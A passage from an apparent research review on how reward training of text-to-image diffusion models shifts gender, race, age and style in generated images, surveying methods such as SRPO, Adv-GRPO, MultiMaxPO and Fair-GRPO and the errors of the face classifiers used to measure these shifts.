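The results for Muscular show no apparent side effects, but Weng and colleagues did not measure the gender, age or identity of the people in the images. Their quality scores would hardly detect a change in any of these. For example, an image of a man fits a prompt for "a person carrying a box" as well as an image of a woman does.

All of the earlier explanations give reasons to expect side effects when muscular bodies are rewarded. The generator probably draws most muscular people as men. The scorer may have learned from photographs in which most muscular people are men. Muscles are also easier to see on bare skin, so the reward may lead the generator to draw people with less clothing.

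Content matching would help with gender only if the matched images showed people of the same gender, and even then only a little. Suppose 90% of the muscular people in the training data are men, compared with 50% of the others. The odds that a person is a man are then nine times as high in the first group as in the second, which makes gender a useful clue for the scorer. With perfect matching by gender, 90% of the content-matched images without the attribute would also show men. But GenTA takes only 15% of its examples without the attribute from that pool, so the share of men among all such examples would rise from 50% to only 56%. The odds ratio would fall from 9 to about 7.

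The network that measured muscularity could share this bias, since it also learned from labelled real images. If so, part of the rise from 51.8 to 62.9 might come from people looking more masculine. This would be easy to check, because the images before and after training can start from the same prompts and noise. A separate classifier could count how many women became men, and comparing the scores of equally muscular men and women would show whether the scorer gives men higher scores simply for being men.

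### Where the "AI look" comes from

Rewards for general beauty also favour a style, although nobody specifies it. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes the "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. It quotes an explanation from Krea, a company that had just released an image generator designed to avoid that look. Krea found that the LAION aesthetic predictor strongly favours women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

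Krea has a product to sell, and the quoted passage gives no figures, but the finding about women fits the audit by Taylor and colleagues.

Krea also blames the averaging of tastes. If one person loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a scorer fitted to both will give high scores to something in between that pleases neither. More data can't fix this, because the two people want different things.

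The look can also arise before reward training. Developers use the aesthetic predictor to select training images, so the base model can learn to produce the kind of images the predictor scores highly. The first explanation would then fit what a designer sees, even though a scorer caused the correlation.

*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes how Krea tried to avoid this in a later generator. Krea used quality scores only to remove extremely poor images, because such scores can penalise deliberate motion blur or softness. Early versions still had problems with high saturation and texture, which a small set of hand-picked images helped correct. Those versions had not yet gone through reward training, so rewards can't be the only cause of oversaturated pictures.

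Rewards did cause other problems. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only beauty and the match with the prompt, the generator could produce attractive images with extra fingers or malformed limbs, so they added a separate reward to penalise these faults. They also trained a language model to expand short prompts, rewarding it based on the resulting images. The language model could settle into a single safe style unless a bonus for variety stayed large enough.

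### Subtracting a scorer's general taste

If a scorer favours a certain look whatever the prompt, a designer can cancel that preference without retraining the scorer. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025; a different Shen from the work on preserving faces in video) does this with a method called SRPO. SRPO scores each image twice with the same model, once with a phrase such as "Realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with an opposite phrase such as "CG Render", and uses the difference between the scores as the reward.

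The scorers they use multiply a list of numbers for the image, $f(x)$, by a list for the text. With $C_1$ for the wanted phrase and $C_2$ for the unwanted one, the reward is

$$r(x) = f(x)^\top C_1 - f(x)^\top C_2 = f(x)^\top (C_1 - C_2).$$

Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish images. Suppose an image scores 0.7 as a realistic photo and 0.4 as a computer rendering, and a red tint adds 0.2 to both scores. The difference is 0.3 with or without the tint, so training on the difference doesn't reward adding it.

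In their main test, they trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, on HPSv2.1. Human raters gave the base model's images the top mark for realism 8.2% of the time. Training on the ordinary score with the same basic method lowered this to 5.9%, and SRPO raised it to 38.9%.

SRPO used about a third as much computing time as the ordinary run, so less training might explain part of the difference. But stopping the ordinary run earlier would probably have brought realism back only to about 8%, so the large gain must come mainly from using the scorer differently. This is strong evidence for the second explanation. The HPSv2.1 score was 0.289 both before and after SRPO, so a designer who watched only that score would have missed the change.

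In a separate test with PickScore, training only on the last quarter of the denoising process produced many more oversaturated or overly smooth images than training on the first quarter. The third explanation therefore also has some support here.

How well subtraction works depends on how well the scorer has learned the two phrases. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the scorer's training data, gave the best results, while the rarer "cyberpunk" produced grid-like artifacts.

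SRPO's subtraction also leaves in place any bias that depends on the phrase itself. Suppose a scorer gives an image of a man 0.8 for "muscular" and 0.3 for "slim", and gives an image of an equally muscular woman 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting the "slim" score from the "muscular" score widens the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.3. A designer could use SRPO to remove a bias toward red tints from a "muscular" reward, but the images might still show more men.

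### What PickScore and readable text cost

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, studied the side effects of two common rewards. They used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3, once with PickScore and once with a program that checks whether the text in an image is readable and correct. Human raters judged the PickScore model's images to be lower in quality (realism, structure and freedom from distortion) than the base model's. They rated images from the model trained for readable text lower in both quality and visual appeal.

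These losses probably have different causes. PickScore scores the whole image, so it must be rewarding some of the wrong things. The text checker doesn't measure beauty, so its reward is incomplete, as the fourth explanation describes.

The remedies differ accordingly. For PickScore, Mao and colleagues collected reference images from another generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the images generated during training scored higher on average than the references, their method, Adv-GRPO, retrained part of PickScore so that the references scored higher again. For text, Adv-GRPO added a reward for similarity to a reference image.

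| | Base model | Flow-GRPO | Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.70 | 22.82 | 21.84 | 22.78 |
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

Adv-GRPO reached almost the same scores as Flow-GRPO, but raters preferred its images for quality 70% of the time under PickScore, and for visual appeal 85.3% of the time under the text reward. So the final score doesn't determine how much the images worsen. The KL penalty, by contrast, eliminated seven eighths of the PickScore gain. Even with Adv-GRPO, PickScore still tended to reduce quality, and the text reward slightly reduced visual appeal.

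Mao and colleagues also replaced the preference model with one that learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones. With anime pictures as references, Stable Diffusion 3 learned to draw in that style. But the replacement model can reward anything the references have in common, and the method doesn't match their content to that of the generated images. If most of the anime pictures show young women, a designer who wants only the drawing style may also get more young women.

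## Whether demographic balance can be rewarded without new imbalances

An even gender mix is a population-level objective, meaning a goal for a set of images. A scorer can judge whether a single portrait looks muscular or painted, but it can't judge gender balance from one portrait.

Suppose a designer wants half of a generator's portraits to show women and has a scorer that recognises gender perfectly. If the scorer gives men and women the same score, the reward is constant and provides no training signal. If it scores women higher, the generator that maximises the score draws only women.

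A KL penalty allows something in between. In the portrait example, with 52% men and $\beta$ = 0.5, a bonus of 0.04 for women would produce an even mix. But the right bonus depends on the prompt. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) found only 6 women among 100 images that the generator SDXL made for "doctor", and none among 100 for "engineer". Balancing the doctors would take a bonus of about 1.4, which would raise the share of women in the designer's portraits from 48% to 94%.

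Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) encountered the constant reward in practice in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*. They gave each image one score for looking like a man and one for looking like a woman, standardised both within the group of images, and added them. Because the two original scores always sum to 1, the standardised scores cancelled exactly, and training left the generator's weights unchanged.

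Li and colleagues addressed this by training on preferences between sets of images. The preferred set came from prompts that name an identity, such as "female engineer", and the rejected set came from the plain prompt. Their measures of imbalance fell by 0.233 for gender and 0.408 for race. But training can also pick up whatever else the generator associates with the word "female", a weakness shared by the generated pairs in GenTA.

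In *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion*, Luan, Ng and Ling (2026) control the mix of attributes without changing the generator's weights. They denoise a batch of images together and adjust the denoising steps until the batch has roughly the desired mix, with a penalty for large adjustments. The target mix can be changed without retraining, but each batch must be optimised separately.

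### Giving each image a target

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, worked out an early way to turn a goal for the batch into a goal for each image. (This is a third Shen, unconnected with SRPO or the video study.) A classifier first estimates the probabilities $p^{(i)}$ that image $i$ belongs to each group. The program then draws as many target labels $u$ as there are images, at random from the desired mix, and hands them out so that the images have to change as little as possible:

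$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \big\|.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a way of matching labels to images. Finding the matching with the least total mismatch is known as optimal transport. Averaging over many random draws gives each image a most likely target and a confidence level for that target, and training ignores targets with low confidence.

For gender, the batch had 24 images and the confidence threshold was 80%. Suppose 20 of them look like men. With an even target, the matching that requires the least total change always gives the "man" labels to the most masculine faces. The ten most masculine images therefore get the target "man", the ten least masculine get "woman", and the four in between get no target. This means the six least masculine of the 20 men have to become women.

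A second term keeps the rest of the picture in place. The original generator makes an image $o$ from the same prompt and noise as the new image $x$, and training adds

$$\big[1 - \cos(\text{CLIP}(x), \text{CLIP}(o))\big] + \big[1 - \cos(\text{DINO}(x), \text{DINO}(o))\big],$$

where CLIP and DINO are the two networks' representations of an image. The weight on this term depends on whether the person has to change. In the gender run it was 8 if the original already matched its target. Otherwise it was 1.6 outside the face and only 0.32 on the face. A third term compares each generated face with the most similar face in a collection of real photographs, to stop the faces from becoming unrealistic.

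Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others. Their bias score is the average difference in share between two groups, so a gender bias of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16. They used two genders and four racial groups, which makes eight combinations.

| Balanced in training | Gender bias | Race bias | Bias across the eight combinations |
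|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gender and race together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Balancing gender alone left race slightly less balanced, and balancing race alone did the same to gender. Both changes are small compared with the differences between occupations, so they may be noise. It is clearer that neither attribute became more balanced when training balanced only the other. Balancing gender alone also barely improved the balance across combinations of gender and race.

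After the joint training on gender and race, the share of people aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, although the training didn't target age. The first explanation would account for this if Stable Diffusion draws women as younger than men. Shen and colleagues don't report ages separately for men and women, so it's hard to say whether that correlation explains the whole drop.

They then added age to the objective, with a target of 75% young and 25% old. The share of older people was 24.8%, gender bias was 0.15 and race bias was still 0.09. Similarity to the original images hardly changed. So adding an attribute to the objective can repair a side effect without bringing back the old imbalances, at least when someone has noticed the side effect.

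Shen and colleagues set the age mix within each combination of gender and race, because a model could meet an overall age target by drawing only young white women and old black men.

The side effects also depend on which part of the generator is trained. Most of these runs trained the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained the image network instead, gender bias fell about as far (to 0.22), but skin texture sometimes got worse, and some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender looked like the other to the lead author. These images were also the most similar to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the text encoder. That may be partly because some faces changed enough to affect the classifier's output but looked less changed to a person. This mismatch is over-optimisation in the sense of the third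 explanation, and a table of bias scores would not show it.

The effect on other prompts was uneven. When asked for a painting of a woman, the trained generator still drew women, and it drew more Asian women than before, but no more Black or Indian women. When Shen and colleagues trained on occupations, sports and personal descriptions together, the generator seemed to draw more people with a blend of male and female features.

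### One score for the whole batch

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, took a more direct route and scored the batch itself. They generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 2, sorted the people into four skin-tone groups with a classifier, and used the reward

$$-\sqrt{\sum_{a} \left(\text{share}_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}.$$

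A batch of 16 images receives the top reward of 0 when each group has four images, and −0.87 when all 16 are in one group. Even a perfectly balanced generator would average about −0.2 on batches of this size because of random variation.

All the images in a batch share this one reward. If 15 people have light skin and one has dark skin, the dark-skinned person's image gets no more credit than the others. Identifying which images help therefore requires comparing many batches, and each training round used 128 batches.

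Zhang and colleagues also trained separate models on two ordinary rewards, ImageReward and a score for drawing the requested objects. They trained a fourth model on all three rewards. The table shows each model's results on all three measures. Skin-tone imbalance is the reward without its minus sign, so lower is better.

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | Requested objects | Skin-tone imbalance |
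|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Requested objects | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

The skin-tone reward produced a modest improvement but lowered both of the other scores. Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward gives higher scores to White faces, so more varied skin tones could lower the ImageReward score even if the pictures were just as good. But the object score also fell, which a preference for White faces can't explain, so some of the damage is probably real.

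Conversely, training on ImageReward made the skin tones less balanced, as Magid and colleagues' results would suggest. Zhang and colleagues call these losses an alignment tax, a term borrowed from language model research. The model trained on all three rewards avoided most of these losses. It kept about three quarters of the improvement in skin-tone balance and still scored far higher on ImageReward than the base model. None of these measures covers gender or age.

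### Crediting the image that adds a missing group

A batch score works better if it also identifies which images improved the batch. Onoda and colleagues do this with a method called MultiMaxPO. Each image $x_i$ gets a score $r_d(x_i)$ for every group $d$, such as how much the person looks Black or Asian. For a set of $k$ images, the objective takes the best score for each group and adds these up:

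$$G_k = \sum_{d} \max_{i \le k} r_d(x_i).$$

In the simplest version, an image's credit is the amount by which $G_k$ would fall without it. Take three portraits:

| | Looks like a man | Looks like a woman | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Portrait 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Portrait 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The set's best scores are 0.9 for a man and 0.9 for a woman, which add up to 1.8. The third portrait gets a credit of 0.7, because without it the best score for a woman would drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The second portrait adds nothing, because the first is a clearer picture of a man. If the scores were added within each image first, every portrait would get 1 and the reward would be constant again.

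In the ideal case, the even mix is the best possible one. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one group, and the generator draws group $d$ with probability $q_d$. The chance that at least one of $k$ images shows the group is $1 - (1 - q_d)^k$, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_k] = \sum_d \left[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\right].$$

If each of $k$ images independently shows group $d$ with probability $q_d$, a small increase in $q_d$ raises the expected number of different groups shown by $k(1 - q_d)^{k-1}$ per unit. For $k > 1$, this gain is larger for rarer groups, so moving some probability from a more common group to a rarer one raises the total until all groups are equally likely. For example, a pair of portraits shows 1.32 genders on average when 80% of portraits are of men, and 1.5 when 50% are. For $k = 1$, the gain is the same for every group and the total is always 1, so scoring single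 images does not reward balance.

Uneven targets are possible but awkward. The designer can give each group a weight. With two groups and $k = 2$, weights of 3 and 1 produce a 75/25 mix. With $k = 5$, the same weights produce a 57/43 mix, and a 75/25 mix would need weights of 81 and 1.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, use a simpler rule, which they call Fair-GRPO. (This Chen did not work on ID-Aligner.) It counts how many of the $N$ images in a batch fall in each group. An image from a group with $N_k$ members gets

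$$\log \frac{N - N_k}{N_k},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With 12 men and 4 women, each woman's image gets +1.1 and each man's gets −1.1. For attributes with more than two groups, Chen and colleagues subtract the average over the groups, so that a balanced batch earns zero. An image's total reward is a weighted sum of its rewards for gender, age and race.

Counting doesn't help when all 16 images show men, because there is no image of a woman to reward and every image gets the same score. MultiMaxPO would still give some credit to whichever man looks most like a woman.

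Onoda and colleagues compared the rules on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with five perceived racial groups. They trained on 1,080 prompts for a person's face that name no occupation, then tested on 200 occupations with 16 images each. CLIP provided the scores during training. A separate classifier, FairFace, labelled the test images, and the balance score was

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 1/D|}{2(1 - 1/D)},$$

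where $p_d$ is a group's share of all the images and $D$ is the number of groups. $F$ is 1 for an even mix and 0 if everyone belongs to one group. The table also includes Weak Guidance, another team's method, which changes how the generator uses the prompt and involves no training.

| | Racial balance $F$ | PickScore (rescaled) | Match with the prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.494 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
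| Each image scored alone | 0.521 | 0.769 | 0.218 |
| Counting, as in Fair-GRPO | 0.561 | 0.784 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.738 | 0.733 | 0.156 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.225 |

Scoring each image alone barely helped. It had some effect only because the standardised scores no longer cancel exactly with five groups. MultiMaxPO did much better than counting with the same prompts, scorer and number of images. Two graded versions of counting did no better than the original, so MultiMaxPO's use of graded scores instead of hard labels can't alone explain the difference.

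The counting run was Onoda and colleagues' own version of a competing method, and it used a different scorer from the one Chen and colleagues built. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Fair-GRPO raised the same generator's overall fairness index from 0.521 to 0.677. The index combines gender, age and race, and covers both neutral prompts and prompts with loaded words such as "professional" or "poor". Rewarding gender balance alone raised the index to 0.630, but race or age could still have become less balanced in that run, since a large gain in one attribute can hide a loss in another.

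MultiMaxPO didn't reach an even mix either. The White share fell from 57% to 27%, but the Latino share rose from 24%, already above a fifth, to 31% and became the largest. The Black share rose from 3% to only 8%. Errors in the scorer may be part of the cause. In a test on real photographs, CLIP labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino, so the training signal for those two groups was unreliable.

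### What else changed

The quality scores in the table suggest that MultiMaxPO's images were at least as good as before. Similarly, Chen and colleagues report that PickScore and the aesthetic score were almost unchanged for Fair-GRPO. However, PickScore could hide a drift towards younger or more attractive faces because it gives higher scores to both. Neither team reports whether age shifted when training balanced only race or gender, as it did for Shen and colleagues. This would be easy to check because the FairFace data include ages.

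In a test by Onoda and colleagues, rewarding a generator for making people look different also did not lead it to add people where they don't belong. On 80 prompts for things such as landscapes, food and empty rooms, people appeared in 1.6% of the images after training, compared with 2.2% before, and the quality scores stayed the same. Training on single-image scores did have a side effect, raising the share of portraits in which the software could find no face from 4% to 11%. With MultiMaxPO, that share fell to 1%.

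The more serious problem was that training to balance gender made the balance worse. Stable Diffusion 3.5 already drew men and women almost equally often for the test occupations, with a FairFace balance score of 0.823 and scores of about 0.99 from two other judges. After training, the FairFace score fell to 0.808 with MultiMaxPO and 0.600 with counting.

Results from a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, suggest why. FLUX drew 91% women for a sample of the training prompts, which name no occupation, but 65% men for the test occupations. Balancing the training prompts therefore meant rewarding images of men, when the occupation prompts already produced too many. MultiMaxPO raised the share of training prompts that produced both genders within 16 images from 48% to 62%. But the occupations stayed at 65% men, and with counting they rose to 71%.

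When Onoda and colleagues trained FLUX on 1,000 prompts about other occupations, the balance score for the test occupations rose from 0.705 to 0.795. The reward worked, but the generator learned something closer to "draw more men" or "draw more women" than to "draw an even mix". A designer should compare the base model's mix on the training prompts with its mix on the prompts users will type. If the two lean in opposite directions, correcting one can make the other worse.

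Chen and colleagues would have been less likely to see this problem, because their training and test prompts come from the same family of templates.

### Balanced totals, skewed combinations

A batch of images can be half men and half women, and half old people and half young, even if all the old people are men and all the young people are women. Fair-GRPO would give every image in such a batch a reward of zero, the value for perfect balance. The fairness index of Chen and colleagues would also rate gender and age as balanced, because it measures the spread of each attribute separately and then combines the results.

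This case is extreme, but the formula for $p^*$ shows that training should normally produce a milder version of it. If the reward is a score for age plus a score for gender, each image's probability changes by an age factor times a gender factor. Both factors cancel when the odds that an old person is a man are divided by the odds that a young person is, so this ratio stays the same however the designer sets the two scores. In the portrait example, the odds are 4 for old faces and 0.82 for young ones, a ratio of 4.9.

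| | Base model | Age and gender balanced separately | All four combinations balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old men | 16% | 34.4% | 25% |
| Old women | 4% | 15.6% | 25% |
| Young men | 36% | 15.6% | 25% |
| Young women | 44% | 34.4% | 25% |
| Men among old faces | 80% | 69% | 50% |
| Men among young faces | 45% | 31% | 50% |

The totals are now even between men and women and between young and old. Old faces have become somewhat more balanced by gender, but young faces have become less balanced, falling from 45% men before training to 31%. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because this mix is closer to the base model than any other mix with even totals.

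The occupation in the prompt can act as another attribute. Onoda and colleagues' balance score pools the images from all 200 occupations, so it would be perfect even if every engineer were Asian and every baker were Black, as long as the totals were even. The results show signs of a mild form of this. If each occupation had the same racial mix as the whole collection, a batch of 16 images would show about 3.8 of the five groups before training and 4.6 after it. The actual averages were 3.3 and 3.7. The gap grew from about 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests that part of the improvement came from different occupations leaning towards different groups. All five groups appeared in 9% of batches before training and 19% after it, compared with the 86% expected if every group were equally likely in each image.

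The remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. Shen and colleagues did this for gender and race, and bias across the eight combinations fell from 0.21 to 0.06. Onoda and colleagues did it for ten combinations, and the balance score rose from 0.530 to 0.746. The rarest combination appeared in 24% of batches, compared with 14% before training and 17% with counting.

The drawback is that the number of combinations multiplies. The last column below shows how many images, on average, a perfectly even generator would need to make to produce every combination at least once.

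| Attributes | Combinations | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 2 | 3 |
| Gender and race (5) | 10 | 29 |
| Gender, race and age (3) | 30 | 120 |
| Gender, race, age and body type (3) | 90 | 457 |

Eight attributes with only two groups each would make 256 combinations and need nearly 1,600 images. Onoda and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt in training. Their method, MultiMaxPO, scores sets with as many images as there are groups, and it needs more images than one set contains, so 30 combinations would take at least 31 images per prompt. It also can't create a combination that the generator never draws, and the more combinations there are, the more of them will be that rare.

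A designer could keep the list short, for example by using InterMit to choose which attributes to correct. She could also balance every pair of attributes and ignore larger combinations. Eight two-group attributes form 28 pairs with four combinations each, and every image counts towards all 28 pairs, so a batch of 16 would often be enough to cover most of them. This approach would still miss some skewed combinations of three attributes, and none of these teams tried it.

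Finer groups are also harder to classify. Onoda and colleagues labelled the test images with three classifiers. The other two agreed with FairFace on 53% to 80% of the faces it labelled White, Black or Asian, depending on the group and the generator, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. On the images where all three gave the same label, the balance score for the ten combinations still rose from 0.376 to 0.771, so the improvement doesn't depend on the disputed faces. But a designer is least able to tell whether a group is still missing when the classifiers disagree about its faces.

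## Which changes count as errors, and how they are measured

Nearly every demographic figure in this literature comes from a program that classifies generated faces by gender, race or age. If the program makes mistakes, a side effect may be larger or smaller than reported, or may not exist.

### How classifier errors distort a shift

Even an accurate classifier can misstate a group's share. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) compared CLIP's labels for Stable Diffusion images with human labels. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the faces were women's, but CLIP put the share at 20.3%. CLIP correctly labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. Because men outnumbered women by more than four to one, CLIP mislabelled more men as women than women as men, which raised its estimate of the women's share.

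If $p$ is the true share of women, and $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_m$ are the shares of women and men that the classifier labels correctly, the measured share is

$$\hat{p} = p\,\alpha_w + (1-p)(1-\alpha_m).$$

Teo and colleagues solve this equation for $p$ to correct the measurement. For four neutral prompts, this reduced the largest error from about 9% of the true share to less than 2%.

The same equation shows that if the two accuracies stay the same, classification errors slightly shrink a before-and-after change but can't create one. The measured change is the true change multiplied by $\alpha_w + \alpha_m - 1$, which is 0.973 for CLIP, so a true rise of 15.7 points in the share of men would appear as 15.3.

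Classifier errors can create an apparent shift if they depend on something the reward changes. Suppose a generator draws equal numbers of men and women at every age, and a classifier labels one in five old women as men. When training raises the share of old faces from 20% to 65%, the measured share of men rises from 52% to 56.5%, although the true share is still 50%. Comparing faces of the same age doesn't expose the mistake, because the classifier labels 60% of old faces as men both before and after training. The designer would conclude that the generator has learned to associate old age with maleness.

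*Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that DeepFace, a widely used face-analysis program, has trouble classifying race in greyscale generated images. A reward for a faded vintage look could therefore change the measured racial mix without changing the people shown. DeepFace also estimated lower ages than human annotators did, especially for men. Magid and colleagues considered measuring skin tone instead of race, but the estimates depended heavily on the lighting and shading in the generated images.

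The classifier's accuracy therefore needs checking under each condition being compared. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a study of how emotion words in prompts change the faces that eight generators draw. Negative emotion words produced more images of men. To rule out classifier error, the researchers generated 4,000 faces for each emotion from prompts that named the gender, race and age. FairFace, the classifier, correctly labelled at least 97% of the faces of each gender under every emotion, so its mistakes can't explain a large shift towards men.

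A designer could do the same for a reward by hand-labelling a few hundred images generated before training and a few hundred generated after it. Teo and colleagues measured their accuracies on real photographs, which worked for an ordinary generator but might not for one that a reward has pushed towards an unusual style.

### Error rates on generated faces

The most direct error rates come from Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated images from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and took each face's correct label from the prompt. They tested three classifiers on 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

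| Classifier | Race correct | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 92.7% |

These figures are probably close to the best case. A generator prompted for a Black woman is likely to draw someone whom any classifier would label that way, but a prompt for "an accountant" can produce ambiguous faces. The test also used only four racial groups and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom classifiers often confuse with other groups.

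Ordinary images are much harder to classify, so classifiers agree less on them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the faces with named groups, every pair of classifiers scored between 0.85 and 1.00. When Onoda and colleagues used five racial groups, including Latino, and prompts that named only an occupation, pairs of classifiers scored between 0.37 and 0.45 on the base model's images. One of their three classifiers was different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

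People also find some of these faces hard to classify. In a test by Wei and colleagues, 19 raters correctly labelled 89% to 97% of White, Black and Asian faces, depending on the group, but often confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. The researchers merged those three groups into one. *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found that a race classifier matched a dataset's labels 84% of the time, more often than human annotators did. Both the classifier and the annotators tended to put White faces in the "Other" category, so agreement between them does not prove that either was right.

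Attractiveness is even harder to measure because it has no correct label, only the average opinion of some group of raters. Wei and colleagues combined four models trained on three sets of ratings. The combined model classified 46% of faces as low in attractiveness when the prompt specified a disgusted person, compared with 3.4% when it named no emotion. The grimace may account for some of that difference. By the same reasoning, a reward that makes people smile could raise their measured attractiveness even if their features stayed the same.

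A large difference can hold up even if the classifier used to measure it is fairly inaccurate. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people in the study's images as men. One reviewer checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Because the sample was so small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14%. But even if DeepFace had labeled a woman as a man in every one of those errors, 62% of the people would still be men. An error rate that high could, however, fully account for a shift of three or four points.

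### When the reward and the classifier share features

A different problem arises when the classifier is built from the same network as the reward. Write $f(x)$ for CLIP's representation of an image $x$, and suppose the reward is $w^\top f(x)$ and the classifier's score for "man" is $v^\top f(x)$, where $w$ and $v$ are directions of length 1. If training moves $f(x)$ by a distance $\delta$ in the direction $w$, the reward rises by $\delta$ and the score for "man" changes by

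$$\delta\, w^\top v.$$

Unless the reward and gender directions are at right angles, raising the reward also changes the gender score. Sometimes the person will look more like a man, but the change could also be in texture or lighting that CLIP associates with men. CLIP's labels can't distinguish the two cases.

For example, Onoda and colleagues used CLIP both to reward racial balance and to measure it. They also measured it with FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model. In their method, the set size is the number of images that compete to represent the groups. The table gives the balance score, where 1 is an even mix.

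| Set size | CLIP (also the reward) | FairFace | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.773 | 0.642 |
| 13 | 0.703 | 0.759 | 0.629 |

All three classifiers' scores rose between set sizes of 1 and 5, so the improvement was real. Beyond 5, only CLIP's score rose, so a designer who measured only with CLIP would have chosen the largest set. Each row comes from a single run, but the rise in CLIP's score is more than twice the usual variation between runs.

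The same risk affects the audit by Magid and colleagues, which used CLIP to find the starting noise and label the people, and tested several rewards built on CLIP. The search may also have selected faces that CLIP labelled as Black or Asian more readily than a person would. ImageReward is the most useful check because it builds on BLIP instead. It still made the collection much Whiter, so shared features are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

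The control reward in that audit partly addresses the problem by showing how often labels change when a reward unrelated to people alters the picture. But it never uses CLIP's features, so it can't reveal errors that arise only when training optimizes images for those features. Magid and colleagues also warn that the control may have biases of its own. Running FairFace on the saved images would be an easy additional test.

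Fixed seeds, meaning the same starting noise before and after, also help distinguish real changes from random labelling errors. Random errors should switch about as many labels from man to woman as from woman to man. In the experiment with attractive faces, 61 labels switched from man to woman and only 3 switched the other way, so random errors are not a plausible explanation. A systematic error could still explain the difference, so someone has to look at the pictures.

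Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön describe a suitable procedure for human raters. Each rater sees two images of the same scene, made from the same seed by different methods and placed left and right at random, without knowing which method made which. The rater chooses the more diverse image, the better match for the caption and the preferred one. To study a reward, a designer could also ask whether both images show the same person.

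Human raters matter most for attributes other than the familiar demographic ones. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compared people's ratings of generated images with those of two vision-language models. The correlation was 0.84 for cases about race, gender, profession and age, but only 0.51 and 0.60 for the remaining categories. Using two models did not always prevent errors. Both rated an image of a woman in an office with hunting trophies 4.00, while people rated it 0.42.

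### Should the score ignore what the prompt leaves out?

A designer who knows that a shift is real still has to decide whether it is an error. One standard is that an attribute the prompt doesn't mention should not affect the score. The best argument for this standard is that a model presented as a measure of image quality should not score a White nurse higher than a Black nurse when the user asked only for a nurse. The standard is also easy to test with matched images, and it doesn't require deciding what the right mix of nurses would be.

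*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* puts this standard into practice for rewards based on CLIP. The method finds the directions in the reward model's features that encode perceived demographics, then removes them before calculating the score. With a single direction $v$, it replaces $f(x)$ with

$$f(x) - \big(v^\top f(x)\big)\,v.$$

The reward then no longer changes when the image moves along $v$. But the filter could also make it harder for the reward model to check an image against a prompt that mentions gender, such as "a female doctor".

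The score can't ignore every attribute that the prompt leaves unmentioned. For example, a good scorer should penalise a hand with six fingers, even though nobody asks for five. So someone has to list the attributes that the score should ignore.

A more serious weakness is that a neutral score can still produce a lopsided collection. In the portrait example, the flawless age scorer raised the share of men, but this standard would not count that change as an error.

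### Should shifts follow real correlations?

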